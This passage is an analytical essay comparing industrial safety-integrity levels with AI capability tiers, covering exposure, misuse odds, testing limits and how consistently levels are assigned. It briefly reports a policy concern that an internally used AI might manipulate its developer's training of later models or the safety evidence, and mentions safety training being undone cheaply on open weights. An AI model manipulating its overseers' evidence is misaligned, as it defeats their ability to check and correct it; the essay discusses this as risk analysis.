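Some safety schemes do limit the total harm. Planners deciding what may be built near a chemical plant often use a *societal-risk curve*, a graph of how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, for example, is at most one accident with 10 or more deaths in 100,000 years, and at most one with 100 or more deaths in 10 million years. An accident that kills ten times as many people should be a hundred times rarer under this guideline.

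If new housing goes up beside the plant, a leak could kill more people, and the site may exceed the guideline even though the tank hasn't changed. Similarly, an unchanged AI model can exceed a risk guideline as it gains users, because it could harm more people.

However, the curve counts deaths per accident, which is hard to apply to a chatbot. If a model gives 100 people the wrong drug dose in 100 separate conversations, that could count as 100 small accidents or as one large accident with a single cause. Under the Dutch guideline the large accident would have to be far rarer, so somebody would have to decide how to count them.

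Aviation accounts for the total differently. The US limit that Koessler and colleagues cite, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, comes from a calculation in certification guidance. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allows one accident from system failure per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and gave each one a hundredth of that allowance.

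The guidance also describes these failures as so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of all aircraft of a given type. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. If each kind of catastrophic failure occurs at the limit, the expected number of each is 0.06, which fits the description. But the expected number across all 100 kinds is six, and a fleet ten times as large would have 60. A limit per hour keeps the total low only while the number of hours stays within the range the limit was designed for.

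### One failure in a million conversations

Suppose a chatbot causes harm in one conversation in a million. The table applies this rate to three services that run the same model with the same safeguards.

| Conversations a week | Expected harmful failures | Failure rate needed for one harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 a week, or one in 19 years | 1 in 52,000 |
| 1 million | 1 a week | 1 in 52 million |
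| 1.2 billion | 1,200 a week | 1 in 62 billion |

The smallest service could run for a decade without anyone discovering the problem. The largest would need a safeguard more than a million times as dependable to have the same number of harmful failures. Its developer could not demonstrate that dependability before release, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about three years of the service's entire traffic without a failure.

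One objection to raising the level is that having more users doesn't put any individual user in more danger. Somebody who has 20 conversations a week faces about a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm each year on any of the three services. The benefits also grow with the number of users, so if the model does more good than harm for a thousand people, it probably does for a billion.

This is a good argument against banning a product for being popular, but a weaker one against improving its safeguards, because the cost of an improvement often doesn't grow with the number of users. Spending $10 million to halve the failure rate would prevent one harm about every 38 years on the smallest service and 600 a week on the largest. Under the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, the company might be justified in refusing to spend the money on the smallest service but not on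 the largest.

Some harms also grow faster than the number of users. Suppose ten employers use different methods to screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects a fifth of the good ones. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 5, even though each employer's decisions are as accurate as before.

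### OpenAI's estimates for suicidal users

When a model has many users, a small percentage of them can be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied this percentage to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people a week.

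OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had mental health experts review them, and then used the guides to estimate how common the conversations were in real traffic. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This estimate includes subtler signs than the estimate for users, so the two don't measure quite the same thing.

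OpenAI says these estimates are initial and may change materially as its methods and users change. Such estimates are hard to make partly because a detector that finds most cases of something rare usually flags some other people by mistake. For example, if 50 people in 100,000 were really at risk and a detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would flag about 150 people, or 0.15%. About two-thirds of those flagged would be false alarms.

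The figures measure something close to exposure in the ISO sense, which is how often the dangerous situation arises. They don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. To estimate the harm, you would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly in that situation.

OpenAI gives only part of that answer. It estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model made responses that fall short of its guidelines 65% less common, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that 91% of the new model's responses met the guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Clinicians who rated responses on mental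 health topics agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so whether a response is bad is partly a matter of judgement.

The number of users matters even if harmful responses are rare. If ChatGPT gave a seriously harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 of those 1.2 million people, it would harm 1,200 people a week. A service with 1,000 weekly users and the same rates would harm about one person every 13 years.

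### One malicious user may be enough

The risk of catastrophic misuse, by contrast, depends on who the users are. A biological attack becomes more likely if they include somebody who wants to carry one out and could succeed with the model's help. A billion people who ask for recipes or homework help add nothing to that risk.

The table shows how likely a model's users are to include at least one person who fits that description, assuming that one person in 100 million does and that the users are a random sample of the population.

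| Users | Expected number of dangerous users | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | Over 99.99% |

Once a model has a billion users, another billion hardly changes the chance that a dangerous person is among them. If one successful misuse would be a catastrophe, the developer should already have its strongest safeguards in place. This is a good reason not to base a capability tier on the number of users once a model is open to the public.

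People who want to build a weapon will look for the model that helps most, so they aren't a random sample of users. A specialist biology model with 10,000 users could attract more of them than a general chatbot with millions.

The number of users still has some effect, because ten attackers make more attempts than one. The size of the effect depends on the threat. A larger audience matters more for CBRN-3, where Anthropic saw the danger in large numbers of users, than for new weapons, which require a well-funded team. Few such teams exist, and doubling a chatbot's audience does not create more of them.

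### When user counts mislead

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't count the model's users. Someone who downloads the model may never open it, or may build it into an app with a million customers.

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once others have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor use, limit requests or withdraw access to those copies. They also cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original model therefore reveal little about altered versions. A low download count does not make an open release safe, because anyone may download the model later.

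A model can also pose risks even if it has no outside users. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company has no plans to release it.

According to Anthropic's July 2026 policy, an AI system that an AI company uses extensively might manipulate how the company trains later models, or the evidence about whether those models are safe. A flaw in a model that only employees use could then affect everyone who uses the next one.

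A user count also doesn't show whether the safeguards were switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic did not run its blocking classifiers on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Dangerous requests were probably less common among contractors than among the public, since whoever hired the contractors could identify them. But if they were equally common, as many would get through in 133 million unfiltered chats as in 665 billion chats filtered by the classifier in the invented example, which misses 1 dangerous request in 5,000.

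### Where exposure already affects the rules

Developers already limit exposure by restricting who can use their strongest models. Anthropic does this with Mythos, and OpenAI does it with GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber features. Vetting reduces the number of users and, if it works, excludes the most dangerous ones. But an approved user can still misuse the model or have their password stolen by someone who will.

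Toh and Jain want to make such restrictions systematic. They observe that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what a developer must do as capability rises, but say little about who may use the result. They propose three tiers of access:

- Models for learning would have limited abilities and be open to everyone, including anonymous users.
- Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises.
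- Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, which would have to accept that the provider logs their use.

A model's tier would depend on its abilities, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record, and the strictest result would apply. So a company could not get a frontier model into the learning tier by selling it as a tutor. Toh and Jain want independent bodies to define the tiers.

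This proposal uses the level to limit a model's audience instead of raising the level as the audience grows. That avoids having to predict how many people will use a model, but the public could not use the strongest models, even for harmless tasks. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is less restrictive because it limits access to particular abilities and leaves the rest open to everyone.

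Anthropic's Risk Reports account for exposure less directly. They assess the combined catastrophic risk from the company's AI systems, and must cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. This helps when small risks from several models add up to a larger one. But the policy's list of required contents does not include the number of users or conversations.

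Under the European Union's AI Act, the number of users can help determine whether a general-purpose model is classed as posing *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties for its provider. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that limit. *Recital 111* of the Act lists the number of business and end users among the criteria for this decision, along with the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use. Annex XIII contains the full list. It also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

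These criteria are part of an overall assessment, so no number of users automatically leads to a particular safeguard. The Act's systemic-risk category also has only one level, which can include both a model with 100 million users and one with a billion.

The Commission's research service has published an outside study on how to measure a model's "reach" for this purpose. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) argues that some systemic risks, such as bias, arise because a model is widely used. In the example of the ten employers, a screening model could shut good applicants out of an entire industry without having any dangerous ability, so a test for dangerous abilities would not find this risk.

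### What should developers count?

A useful measure would count opportunities for a particular harm, in a unit suited to that harm, because a single total for the whole model loses too much information.

| Harm | What to count | What total users would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to a vulnerable person | Conversations in which the situation arises | Most users are never in that situation |
| Help with a catastrophic weapon | People who could get the help, and conversations without working safeguards | One capable attacker may be enough |
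| Sabotage by an AI agent | Actions it can take without approval, and the systems it can change | An internal model may have no outside users |
| The same mistake across an industry | Share of the industry's decisions that rely on one model | A few large customers may make most of the decisions |
| Misuse of published weights | Everyone who could obtain and run a copy | The developer cannot see who uses it |

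The choice of unit can change the exposure class even for the same harm. In ISO's examples, a long-haul lorry spends less than 1% of its operating time in reverse, which is class E2, but it reverses on almost every drive, which is class E4. ISO recommends counting occasions instead of time when an existing fault would cause trouble soon after the situation begins. Conversations are therefore a better unit than hours of use for a chatbot that may give dangerous advice in its first reply.

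ISO also warns analysts not to divide driving situations too finely, because each one then looks rare and the ASIL falls. An AI developer could lower its safety level in the same way by counting suicidal conversations separately for each language, age group and time of day. It should group all the conversations in which the same failure could cause the same harm.

The count doesn't have to be precise. Each ISO exposure class from E1 to E4 covers situations about ten times as likely as those in the class below, and when there is reasonable doubt the analyst chooses the higher class. Tenfold steps would suit AI too, since an estimate like OpenAI's 0.15% could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

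For equipment that waits to act, such as an airbag, ISO multiplies how often it is needed by how long a fault could go unnoticed. The same idea applies to a faulty model update. An update that harms 1,200 people a week would harm about 170 if found after a day and about 15,600 if found after three months. Good monitoring can therefore reduce the harm without reducing the number of users.

A developer must choose its safeguards before it knows how popular a model will be. It could state the exposure it has planned for, such as 10 million medical conversations a week, and review the safeguards before that number grows tenfold. After such an increase, the expected number of harmful failures would stay the same only if each conversation were ten times less likely to cause harm, a reduction equal to one step on the SIL scale.

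## Why do integrity levels stop at four, and where should AI levels stop?

The SIL scale stops at four because nobody can credibly show that a single programmable safety system is more dependable than SIL 4 requires. If a plant needs more protection than that, its designers have to add a different kind of safeguard or make the plant less dangerous. AI scales grade what models can do, which has no known limit, and the people who write them have struggled to say what the top levels should require. An AI scale could instead stop at the highest level for which there is evidence that the safeguards work.

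### The rule at SIL 4

IEC 61508 does not allow a single electronic safety system to be credited with fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 demands, or fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour. Its introduction describes these limits as what complex programmable systems can currently achieve. Three controllers that vote on each decision still count as one system, so the limits apply to them together.

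IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants such as refineries, is stricter. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) ruled out any function above SIL 4 and told companies to avoid SIL 4 itself where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and to maintain over the life of a plant. A company that still wanted a SIL 4 function could justify it either by demonstrating through analysis and testing that the function met its target, or by combining extensive operating experience of the components in similar conditions with enough data on hardware failures.

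IEC (2016) tightened the rule in the second edition. It now covers any requirement to reduce a risk more than 10,000 times, even if the company spreads the reduction over several electronic systems. Two SIL 2 functions therefore don't get a company out of the review, in which it must consider whether it can:

- change the vessels or pipework to remove or reduce the hazard at its source;
- add protection that does not rely on instruments;
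- make the accident less severe, for instance by keeping less hazardous material on site;
- make the event that starts the accident less likely.

Without a relief valve, the pressure vessel from the earlier example needed a SIL 4 trip system, because the system had to reduce the risk by a factor of 50,000. Adding the valve lowers the requirement to SIL 2. A spring operates the valve, so a programming error in the trip system cannot disable it. The company could also buy a vessel strong enough to hold the highest pressure the feed can produce. The feed pressure could then no longer burst the vessel, so the trip system would not need a SIL for that hazard.

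If the requirement is still above 10,000 after this review, the company should consider dividing it among independent layers, and it must calculate how likely those layers are to fail together. IEC warns that two trip systems with different sensors and controllers may still depend on similar shut-off valves. The maintenance schedule can also make joint failure more likely. If two simple devices each have a PFD of 0.01, multiplying the figures gives a joint failure in 1 demand in 10,000. But if technicians always test both on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test, and the joint figure rises to about 1 in 7,500.

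*The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) is a guide to the changes in the standard, written by an engineer at the certification company DNV GL. Derbyshire notes that the first edition told companies to avoid SIL 4 but said little about how. He thinks the new clauses allow a better-informed judgement. He also quotes a clause that excludes the programming of SIL 4 applications from the standard.

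### How much testing would SIL 5 take?

IEC's stated reason for avoiding SIL 4 is that it is hard to achieve. It is also hard to prove. Suppose a safety function fails in a fraction p of demands. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than p, testers need enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%, which works out at

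n ≈ 3 ÷ p

The same reasoning applies to hours of continuous running. The table shows how much failure-free evidence each level requires, using the upper limit of its band.

| Level | Demands without a failure | Running time without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |
| An imaginary SIL 5 | 300,000 | 340,000 years |

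If each simulated emergency takes ten minutes, 30,000 of them take about seven months of continuous testing, which is expensive but possible. A hypothetical SIL 5 would take almost six years. Testing takes much longer for functions that run all the time. Even 1,000 identical machines would need 34 years to accumulate the evidence for SIL 4.

These are best cases. A single failure during the tests raises the number of demands required from 30,000 to about 47,000. If programmers fix the fault that caused it, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again. As with the misuse classifier, the tests must also resemble real emergencies.

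Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that this kind of testing cannot establish the very low failure rates expected of software that lives depend on. They also considered getting around this limit by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail in 1 demand in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand only once in 10,000. Testers can check each version with 300 demands. But different teams may make the same mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their failures may not be independent, and checking the joint figure directly still takes 30,000 demands.

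This objection also applies to IEC's layers. Engineers can partly answer it when the layers work on different physical principles, because they can inspect a spring-loaded valve and see that it contains no software. They have much less evidence to rely on when both layers are programs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem from the other direction, by asking what a long run without failures allows people to predict. They used Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives. If they begin with no useful opinion about the failure rate and then see t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

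t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for ten years without failing has only an even chance of running for another ten. To be 99% sure that it will survive the next year, someone would need to have watched it run for 99 years without failing.

Later Bayesian work is more hopeful, because engineers usually do have a useful opinion. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, start from the probability that a program contains no relevant faults at all. Suppose a mathematical proof and careful reviews make engineers 90% sure of this. A faulty program might still have got through its first run by luck, with some probability x. After a successful run, the chance that the program survives another of the same length is

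(0.9 + 0.1x²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x)

This never falls below 97%, whatever x is. That minimum depends mostly on the engineers' prior belief, and it drops to 83% if they were only 50% sure at the start.

The method suits a short shut-off program that someone can prove correct, but it offers little for a classifier that screens requests to an AI model. Its guarantee depends on the probability that the system has no faults, which is close to zero for a large neural network since it will almost certainly misjudge some inputs. A developer is left with something closer to the 3 ÷ p rule, whose assumptions fail when attackers search for weak points.

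### An AI scale with an open top

SIL 4 is the highest level that people may claim for a safeguard, however dangerous the plant is. A capability tier measures the danger itself, so the top tier has to cover models that nobody has built yet.

Anthropic left the top of its scale open. It says it deliberately kept ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" because it could not yet tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised that whenever a model needed ASL-3, it would run a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. But it was still working out which abilities would require ASL-4, so it had nothing definite to test against. Five months later, it added a threshold for new weapons.

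The same policy was vague about the safeguards for automated AI research. Beyond the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by states and a strong argument that the model was not pursuing goals of its own. It would specify the details once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

Protecting model weights from states has proved to be the hard part. *SL5*, the fifth of RAND's security grades, is meant to protect them even when the most capable cyber powers make stealing them a top priority. Anthropic used SL5 to show how difficult its own higher safety levels might become, quoting RAND's view that reaching it "will likely require assistance from the national security community". A company can add guards and encryption itself, but it lacks a government's knowledge of what foreign intelligence services can do.

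When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it recognised that it might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone, and it hoped governments would help by the time models needed them. Governments had not provided that help by 2026.

IEC had a requirement that a single safeguard could not reliably meet, and Anthropic had one that a single company could not reliably meet. IEC keeps the target and tells the company to change the plant. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic kept its target as advice to the industry and changed what it promised to do itself. Its reason was that careless competitors would continue anyway. This has no close parallel in refineries, where one owner building a safer plant does not make a neighboring plant more dangerous.

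### What happened when a model reached the top tier?

Critical was the highest tier in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model was Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development at that point until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that tier.

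This solves part of Anthropic's problem. OpenAI did not have to predict the right safeguards years ahead, but the tier still had a definite consequence, because work would stop until OpenAI had specified the safeguards in writing.

The first real case was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI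 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

The tier clearly had some effect, since OpenAI tightened its controls and restricted access before the release. But Critical became a grade that a product can have, subject to conditions, rather than a limit the company would not cross.

The Critical grade also has no upper limit. A later model that is ten times better than Astra at breaking into computers would also be Critical, even though safeguards that were adequate for Astra might not be enough for it. SIL 4, by contrast, stops at a PFD of 0.00001, so a SIL 4 rating would not be sufficient for a trip system that needs a PFD of 0.000001.

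### Should the upper levels stay open?

The case for leaving the higher AI levels open is a good one. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, people mainly used language models for chat. By 2026 the models could browse the web, run code and operate computers. A detailed ASL-4 written in 2023 would probably have covered the wrong things. Even for cyberattacks, Anthropic had no firm threshold in 2024. It promised to keep assessing them, partly because the same skills help defenders. A company that commits too early may also spend its security budget on an outdated threat.

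But leaving a level open in order to learn only works if people learn faster than models improve, and so far they often haven't. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk and found the results ambiguous. It says more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

A commitment to apply an undefined level is also weak, because a company can't break a commitment to apply ASL-4 if ASL-4 has no requirements. The company has to write those requirements as a model approaches the threshold, when strict ones would be hardest to meet. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard in the month it first had to apply it, which shows that the pressure to weaken requirements is real. The IEC committee, by contrast, wrote the SIL 4 rule for a whole industry, and no single company's product was held up until it decided.

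OpenAI's halt is the better of the two designs because it sets a default for a level that hasn't been defined. A model that needs such a level should stay unreleased, or untrained, until somebody has specified the safeguards and tested them. Specifying them is the easier part, and IEC requires more than that at SIL 4, where a company must also show that the safety function meets its target.

### A SIL 4 rule for AI

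An AI version of the rule could start by limiting the credit a developer takes for any one safeguard. If 300 skilled testers all fail to beat a classifier, the 3 ÷ p rule supports a claim that at most about 1 in 100 attackers would succeed, provided the testers resemble the attackers the classifier will face. The developer could then claim no more than that for the classifier, however well it does on automatic tests. If the model needed more protection, the developer would go through a review like IEC's.

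| IEC's question about a plant | A similar question about an AI model |
|---|---|
| Can designers remove the hazard at its source? | Can the developer leave dangerous material out of the training data? |
| Can they add protection that does not rely on instruments? | Can somebody add protection that does not rely on an AI, such as DNA suppliers checking their orders? |
| Can they make the accident less severe? | Can the developer limit the systems that the model can reach? |
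| Can they make the starting event less likely? | Can it restrict the model to vetted users? |

The invented misuse example shows how the rule might work. With 50 serious attempts a year, the safeguards together could let through at most 2 in a million. Two independent safeguards with a credit of 1 in 100 each let through 1 in 10,000, which is 50 times too many. A third such safeguard would reduce this to 1 in a million. Or, if vetting users cut serious attempts to one every two years, the limit would rise to 2 in 10,000 and two safeguards would be enough. A developer that could do neither would not release the model.

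The weak point is again the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Two classifiers trained on the same examples can miss the same attacks, just as two shut-off valves of the same type can fail from the same fault. Confirming the figure of 2 in a million directly would take about 1.5 million attacks. The developer would do better to combine safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as a classifier, an identity check and a supplier who refuses to ship the materials.

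Some models might fail the review even if nobody outside the company could use them. If a model would be catastrophic in the hands of a hostile state, and no one can yet protect its weights from such a state, vetting customers does not help. Under a SIL 4 rule, nobody should build such models yet.

Governments and companies have already accepted something like this in principle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). There, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define such thresholds too. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI later asked developers to state the conditions under which they would not go ahead with a model.

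Drawing the line is harder, and Raman and colleagues do not draw it themselves. They point out that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to give a wide range of plausible risks instead of a clear limit. They advise aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, involving people outside the companies, and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates.

The margin matters most for a rule against building, because a developer discovers many of a model's abilities only after training it. The rule would have to take effect early, for instance by requiring a pause when a partly trained model reaches a warning level. Some pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. A rule that applied to every developer would at least address the complaint that careful companies fall behind careless ones, which a company's own policy cannot do.

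Such a rule would also need to allow exceptions, or developers would have little reason to work on the missing safeguards. IEC's conditions for allowing SIL 4 are a reasonable model. For the theft of weights, the equivalent of an explicit demonstration might be that a friendly government's hackers make a long, well-funded attempt to steal them and fail.

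## How reliably can anyone assign a level?

Competent teams often assign different integrity levels to the same hazard, sometimes two or three steps apart. They disagree partly because they assume different facts, so better information helps, though written rules have had mixed results. Capability tiers have fewer steps to disagree about, but the available tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

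### Three groups grade a driverless pod

In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues asked twelve engineers with car safety experience to work out ASILs for a small driverless pod. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel. Eight of the engineers had taken part in committee discussions on ISO 26262.

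The engineers worked in three groups of four, and every group graded the same two events in four rounds of 25 minutes. The researchers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, they handed out written rules for severity and controllability. Under these rules, for example, hitting a pedestrian with a pod at more than 16 km/h scored S2 if the pedestrian was moving at less than 2 km/h, and S3 if the pedestrian was moving faster.

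| Round | Written rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, two groups gave the collision the second-strictest level, while the third group thought it needed only ordinary quality management. In the third round, the same groups had the rules in front of them, yet no two groups agreed on either event. The researchers had shortened the rules for the workshop and left out details such as whether a collision was head-on or from the side, so the engineers made their own assumptions. Controllability ratings varied more with the rules than without them.

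The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability. Even the agreement on braking in the last round was partly luck, since one group had rated the severity S2 and the others S1.

Three groups and two events are a small sample, and the standard requires assessors to judge how well drivers can cope, which is awkward for a pod without a driver. But the groups were specialists using their own industry's method, and they worked from the same description of the pod.

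### Machines, robots and fuel tanks

*From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger test with 18 hazards, half from mobile machines such as loaders and half from a robot cell. Participants graded each hazard by two standard methods for machinery, one of which gives a SIL. For 14 of the 18 hazards, the SIL answers ranged from no SIL to SIL 3, the highest the method allows. When the hazard was a robot dropping a product, six answers were no SIL, five were SIL 1, five were SIL 2 and one was SIL 3.

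Missing facts explain some of this. For a case in which a machine lost its steering, the industry standard that supplied the example suggested a level equivalent to SIL 3. The average answer was below SIL 2, probably because the description did not mention that the machine might be in traffic. With the method that does not use SILs, participants matched the suggested level more often when the description was easier to read. They typically spent about 40 minutes on nine cases, so a proper analysis of a real machine should give better results.

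The level also depends on the method. For the mobile machines, the same people grading the same hazard reached equivalent levels with both methods only 51% of the time. The SIL method was stricter in 34% of the answers and more lenient in 15%. Its table assigns at least SIL 2 to any hazard in the highest severity class, however unlikely, and Malm and colleagues point out that a good analyst can imagine a death in nearly every case.

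Process engineers have the same difficulty when they compare risk graphs with layers of protection analysis (LOPA), the calculation used for the pressure vessel. *Risk Graphs and LOPA Viewed through a Lens of Application* (2018) describes a project that applied both methods to nearly 100 scenarios. It warns that the results may disagree, although both methods were calibrated to the same risk criteria. Coarse categories are one likely reason. Suppose a risk graph allows only "a tenth of the time" or "always" for how often people are in the danger zone. If a worker is there a fifth of the time, the cautious answer is "always", which overstates the exposure fivefold. LOPA can use 0.2. *An improved risk graph approach for determination of safety integrity levels* adds that subjective definitions can make the results inconsistent and the SILs too high.

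Calculating a level still requires judgement, however. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies of tank overfilling that British fuel depots had submitted after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot. The assumed probability that the spilt fuel would ignite ranged from 0.03 to 0.9. Some of this spread may reflect real differences between sites, but many of the figures had no proper justification. Some studies also counted low staffing twice, first to reduce the probability that someone would be near the tank and then to reduce the probability of a death. Only one study tested how much its result would change if an input was wrong.

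Despite these differences, 11 of the 15 studies set a target of SIL 2, though their calculations agreed less closely. Going by the shortfalls that Chambers and colleagues list, only two of the 11 needed a probability of failure in the SIL 2 band. Eight needed SIL 1 or less, and one needed SIL 3. Most of the companies chose more protection than their own calculations required, which may have been wise given how uncertain those calculations were.

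### The zone of ambiguity

Assigning a capability tier doesn't require estimating how often fuel will ignite or a pedestrian will step out, but the tier's threshold can be hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared developers' 2025 frameworks and found that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's thresholds were clearly linked to particular tests or scores. Without a clear link, two teams could get the same results from the same tests and still disagree about the tier.

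The AI company xAI set a target that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Two teams would probably agree on whether a model met that target. But the target measures how often the model answers, not how much its answers would help someone build a weapon, and the Future of Life Institute notes that xAI did not tie it to any threat scenario. Precise rules, including those for ASILs, can lead testers to agree on a wrong answer.

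In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" between models clearly below a threshold and those clearly above it. Its example was biology, where failing the quick tests would have indicated low risk, but passing them didn't show whether the risk was low or high.

A test can lose its value as models improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that every dangerous model passes a certain quiz. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to 69%. If general progress means that 90% of harmless models pass a few years later, a pass raises the chance from 10% to just 11%. A fail would still rule out danger, but few new models would fail.

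In such cases, Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, as it did with ASL-3. It also acknowledged that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can also watch people try the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

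The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind laboratories use to deliver genes. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the sequence, so AI made no detectable difference on that measure.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the chance of success, made no difference or more than doubled it.

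The trial was too small to settle the question because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 18.8% to complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. At the completion rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting AI's effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would take over 600 participants.

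The participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. They had four hours of training with them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

However, the trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. The researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, and split the process into separate tasks. Finishing those tasks would not show that a novice could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project.

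A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not determine the tier. Anthropic's threshold concerns "significant" help to people with basic training, and the company has not said whether that means multiplying their chance of success by 1.4, 2 or 10. The pod engineers, by contrast, had a table for converting their ratings into a level.

### Errors peculiar to models

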